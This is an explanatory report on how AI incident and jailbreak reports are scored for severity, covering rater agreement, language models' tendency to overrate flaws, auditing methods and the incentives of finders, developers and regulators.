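The best direct evidence on AI incidents comes from a small pilot. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on the tracker's ten categories of harm. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Agreement on severity was 0.31, which is usually described as "fair". Agreement was higher, at 0.56, on the risk level each incident would have under the EU's AI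 Act.

Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but other studies of AI harm have also found poor agreement on severity. *DisaBench* and a study of mental-health advice suggest two different reasons.

In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts for harm to disabled people. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). Worked examples for each level should help raters like these use the numbers more consistently.

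Examples would help less with the disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated AI responses about mental health. On the severity of potential harm, the reliability of a single rater was 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.41. Reaching 0.8 would take about 18 experts by the standard formula for averaging raters. The three experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, partly because they held different views on what an AI should do in such conversations, and averaging their ratings would hide that dispute.

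Scorers may also disagree about what they are scoring. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found several recurring ambiguities. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could record this as one incident or one per family, and it isn't clear when the harm started or ended. Two scorers who make different choices here will probably give different severities even if they agree on the facts.

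Some facts can also never be recovered, such as those in destroyed logs. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it. One of the database's classification schemes labels each fact as "known" or "potential" and records the annotator's reasoning. These labels let a reviewer see whether two scorers disagree about what happened or about how bad it was.

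People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters agreed on whether an incident matched a description, such as an injury involving a self-driving car. The average kappa between people was 0.56 for self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots. These figures are rough too, because each topic had three or four raters, but they support breaking a severity judgement into smaller questions.

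### Language models as scorers

The Incident Tracker uses a language model to score incidents because there are too many for people to score. MIT compared eight models' scores with the ones its two reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, several models' agreement with those scores matched or exceeded the 0.31 agreement between the two reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Repository therefore describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts.

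The claim is fair, but 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are, because an answer that two people reach after discussion is probably less erratic than either person's first attempt. On the AI Act risk levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. MIT then improved the instructions until one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human figure, but tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT plans to use a separate, held-back set in future, which would be a much better test.

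A model can also give different answers about the same incident on repeated runs. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was 69% consistent. High consistency helps when comparing reports, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

When models misjudge the severity of a security report, they tend to rate it too high. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 real reports from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws. The best combination of model and prompt rated 49.6% of the reports correctly, compared with 39.2% for rating everything Medium. Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports.

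Feng and colleagues suggest that a scorer needs only one plausible route to serious harm to justify a high score, whereas a low score implies that no such route exists, which reports rarely show. This explanation probably applies to people as well.

Most of the models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones would probably be more accurate. Feng and colleagues tried a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After another copy of the model rewrote the report to separate evidence from claims, the score fell to 4.2.

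Huntr's published score for the flaw was 8.1 and NVD's was 3.5, and it's not obvious which is right. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous report.

According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), persuasive commentary in the original reports also contributed to wrong classifications in the Incident Tracker. The tracker therefore first extracts a list of harms, then rates their severity in a separate step without the commentary. Even so, spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

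Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for flaws in critical software, provides a larger test. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the Mythos model had rated High or Critical. They found that 1,587 were real but confirmed only 1,094 as High or Critical, so the model had overrated about 31% of the real flaws. The check covered only flaws with high ratings, so it couldn't find flaws that the model had underrated.

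*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the findings that both rated, the model marked 91.5% as High or Critical and the maintainers marked 51.3%. Maintainers may prefer low ratings because they have to fix the flaws, but the firms Anthropic hired, which don't have to fix them, also lowered many ratings.

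Adding more models as scorers may not improve accuracy much. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had several models score over 31,000 software flaws and found that the models got many of the same ones wrong. Combining their answers improved the results only slightly. If two scorers each miss 20% of grave reports independently, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same reports, the figure stays at 20%. A person is therefore likely to be a more useful second scorer than another model, at least for reports that could be grave.

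Two models in Feng and colleagues' tests answered all the CVSS questions and then gave a total of 9.8 when the correct total was 10.0. This kind of error is easy to remove because ordinary software can calculate the total from the answers.

### Auditing without many outcomes

Ideally, a developer would check its scores against the harm that followed. It can do this for common, minor incidents, but severe harms are so rare that even the Brier score is almost no help. Four other checks need few or no observed outcomes.

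A team can track the share of reports it rates at each severity level. If it receives 400 reports a month and usually rates 5% of them Critical, it should expect about 20 Critical reports. Chance alone would produce 30 or more in only about one month in fifty, so a month with 35 is worth investigating.

A change in scores may have nothing to do with the scorers, because a new model or a jailbreak that spreads online can change what people report. Growth in use can also raise the number of reports. Reported crashes of self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles because the cars drove many more miles. A developer should likewise compare its count of Critical reports with how much people use its models.

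**Rescoring old cases blind** can show whether standards have drifted. The team removes the levels from some old reports, mixes them with new ones and has people score the whole set. The old reports haven't changed, so any consistent shift in their levels must come from the scorers or their instructions. If 40 out of 200 levels change and 30 of those go up, standards have almost certainly drifted. An even split between increases and decreases, like the one in Wunder and colleagues' follow-up, suggests that scorers are inconsistent instead.

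A jailbreak's capability gain depends on which other tools exist, so anyone who rescores a report from 2025 needs a list of the tools available at the time. Without one, auditors will mistake progress in AI for lenient scoring.

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A developer could similarly mix invented jailbreak reports of known severity with real ones and count how many its scorers rate correctly. This directly measures the share of grave reports that scorers recognize as grave, even in a month with no real ones. It may also keep scorers alert, since people tend to miss things they rarely see.

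A small set of inserted cases gives only a rough estimate of scorers' recall. If they catch 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The test cases may also be too easy, because the team will choose cases that its experts agree are grave, and scorers are least likely to get those wrong. Somebody also has to know which reports are fake, so that nobody suspends a model because of one.

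Whenever someone overrides a severity level, the log should record who did it, the old and new levels, and the reason. If managers change 40 levels in three months and lower 34 of them, they could be responding to commercial pressure, or they could be rightly correcting first ratings from a model that scores too high. Blind rescoring of those 34 reports would help to show which. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale doesn't allow reviewers to lower a level, so a log kept under it would contain only increases and couldn't reveal this kind of pressure.

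### Grave reports among the low ones

A team might hope to find its worst mistakes by rechecking a random sample of the reports it rated low. In the staffing example, the tight rule left 360 reports unflagged, and three of them were truly urgent. Suppose those three are grave and that anyone who rechecks one will recognise it. If the team rechecks n reports, the chance of missing all three is

(360 − n)(359 − n)(358 − n) / (360 × 359 × 358)

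| Reports rechecked | Chance of finding at least one of the three |
|---|---|
| 36 | 27% |
| 90 | 58% |
| 180 | 88% |
| 227 | 95% |

The team has to recheck 227 reports, or 63% of the pile, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, and 354 for a 95% chance of finding all three.

Finding no grave reports in the sample isn't very reassuring either. If the pile contained 27 of them, a sample of 36 would still miss them all about one time in 20. A team that rechecks 10% of its low-rated reports and finds no grave ones can conclude that its scorers aren't making this mistake constantly, but they may still make it sometimes.

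Sampling works better over a longer period. If three grave reports go into the low pile every month and the team rechecks 36 reports from that pile each month, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one grave report within ten months. Finding one would show the team that its rule has a gap, but about 30 grave reports would have gone into the low pile over those ten months.

For rare, grave harms, it makes more sense to choose which reports to recheck than to sample them at random. The team could pick those where two scorers disagreed, where a missing fact could raise the level to Critical, or where the subject is a weapon capable of mass casualties. If 60 of the 360 reports meet at least one of these conditions and include two of the three grave ones, rechecking all 60 finds both. A random sample of 60 would have only about a 42% chance of including at least one of the three.

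These conditions will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so a small random sample is still worth keeping. Inserted cases also help if the person who invents them tries to get them past the conditions as well as the scorers.

### Who gains from a high or low score

Finders usually gain from high scores because, as Feng and colleagues note, rewards for reporting flaws typically grow with severity. They also note that the finder and the software's owner negotiate the final level on a site such as Huntr. A finder can exaggerate without being dishonest, because someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak has thought hard about the harm it might cause and has had little reason to look for evidence that it would cause none.

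Developers gain from low scores, which protect their reputation and revenue. They may also have a reason to avoid scoring a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide on their own when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic grade reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by rubrics that finders can't see, and they require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting a report.

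The developers also have a reasonable case. If a finder publishes a working jailbreak before there is a fix, criminals can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements address this risk. A developer that disputes a severity level may be right, since it can search its logs for misuse and test whether other models give the same help. A detailed public rubric would also show finders what to claim to get a higher reward.

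Practice also varies within a company. Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened this channel after the US government's action against Fable 5.

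Regulators have different incentives. The public will remember a regulator that ignored a warning before a disaster, while few people outside the industry will notice a needless restriction. Suppose missing a grave report does 20 times as much harm as acting on it. By the threshold rule, a regulator should act when the probability of harm is above 5%. If officials expect 100 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm, they will act at 1%. Regulators can also be too lenient, for example if they depend on the industry for expertise.

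### Who should score

Each possible scorer knows something that the others don't:

| Scorer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the usage logs and can act immediately | Gains from a low level |
| Finder | Knows the technique best | Gains from a high level and can't see the logs |
| Independent coordinator | Can apply one rubric to every developer | Needs the developers' data, and perhaps their money |
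| Regulator | Can demand evidence and enforce a decision | May fear a miss more than a false alarm |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports in the medium term, with outside specialists checking the most dangerous outputs. Having one body grade reports would make severity levels comparable between companies, which no developer can do alone. The clearinghouse would also warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

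The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks that many attackers would like to steal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers should fund the rewards it pays. If developers also paid for the grading, the clearinghouse could come under pressure to please them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the top-rated ones later failed.

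For now, it seems best for the developer to give the first score, because an urgent report can't wait for a committee. The finder should be able to submit a score too. If the two scores differ widely, an independent expert could decide within a few days, and the developer could apply the precautions for the higher level until then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar right of appeal. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the override would appear in published statistics.

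Appeals correct only scores that are too low, because a finder has no reason to complain about one that is too high. If appeals are the only source of corrections, levels will gradually rise. The expert should therefore also review some reports that nobody has appealed, without seeing the original level.

Developers could publish the number of reports at each severity level, the time taken to fix them, and the number of overrides in each direction without revealing how a jailbreak works. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of software flaws. Once it has reported a flaw, the entry shows the available severity ratings from its model, the outside firm and the maintainer side by side (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity could measure the gap between the model's ratings and the maintainers' only because Anthropic had published both sets of ratings.

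Each entry also has a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but if Anthropic publishes them later, anyone can recompute the code and check that nobody has changed them. A ledger of jailbreaks could work the same way. The hashes wouldn't show whether a developer had left a report out, so whoever found the jailbreak should receive a copy of its hash and be able to check that it appears in the ledger.
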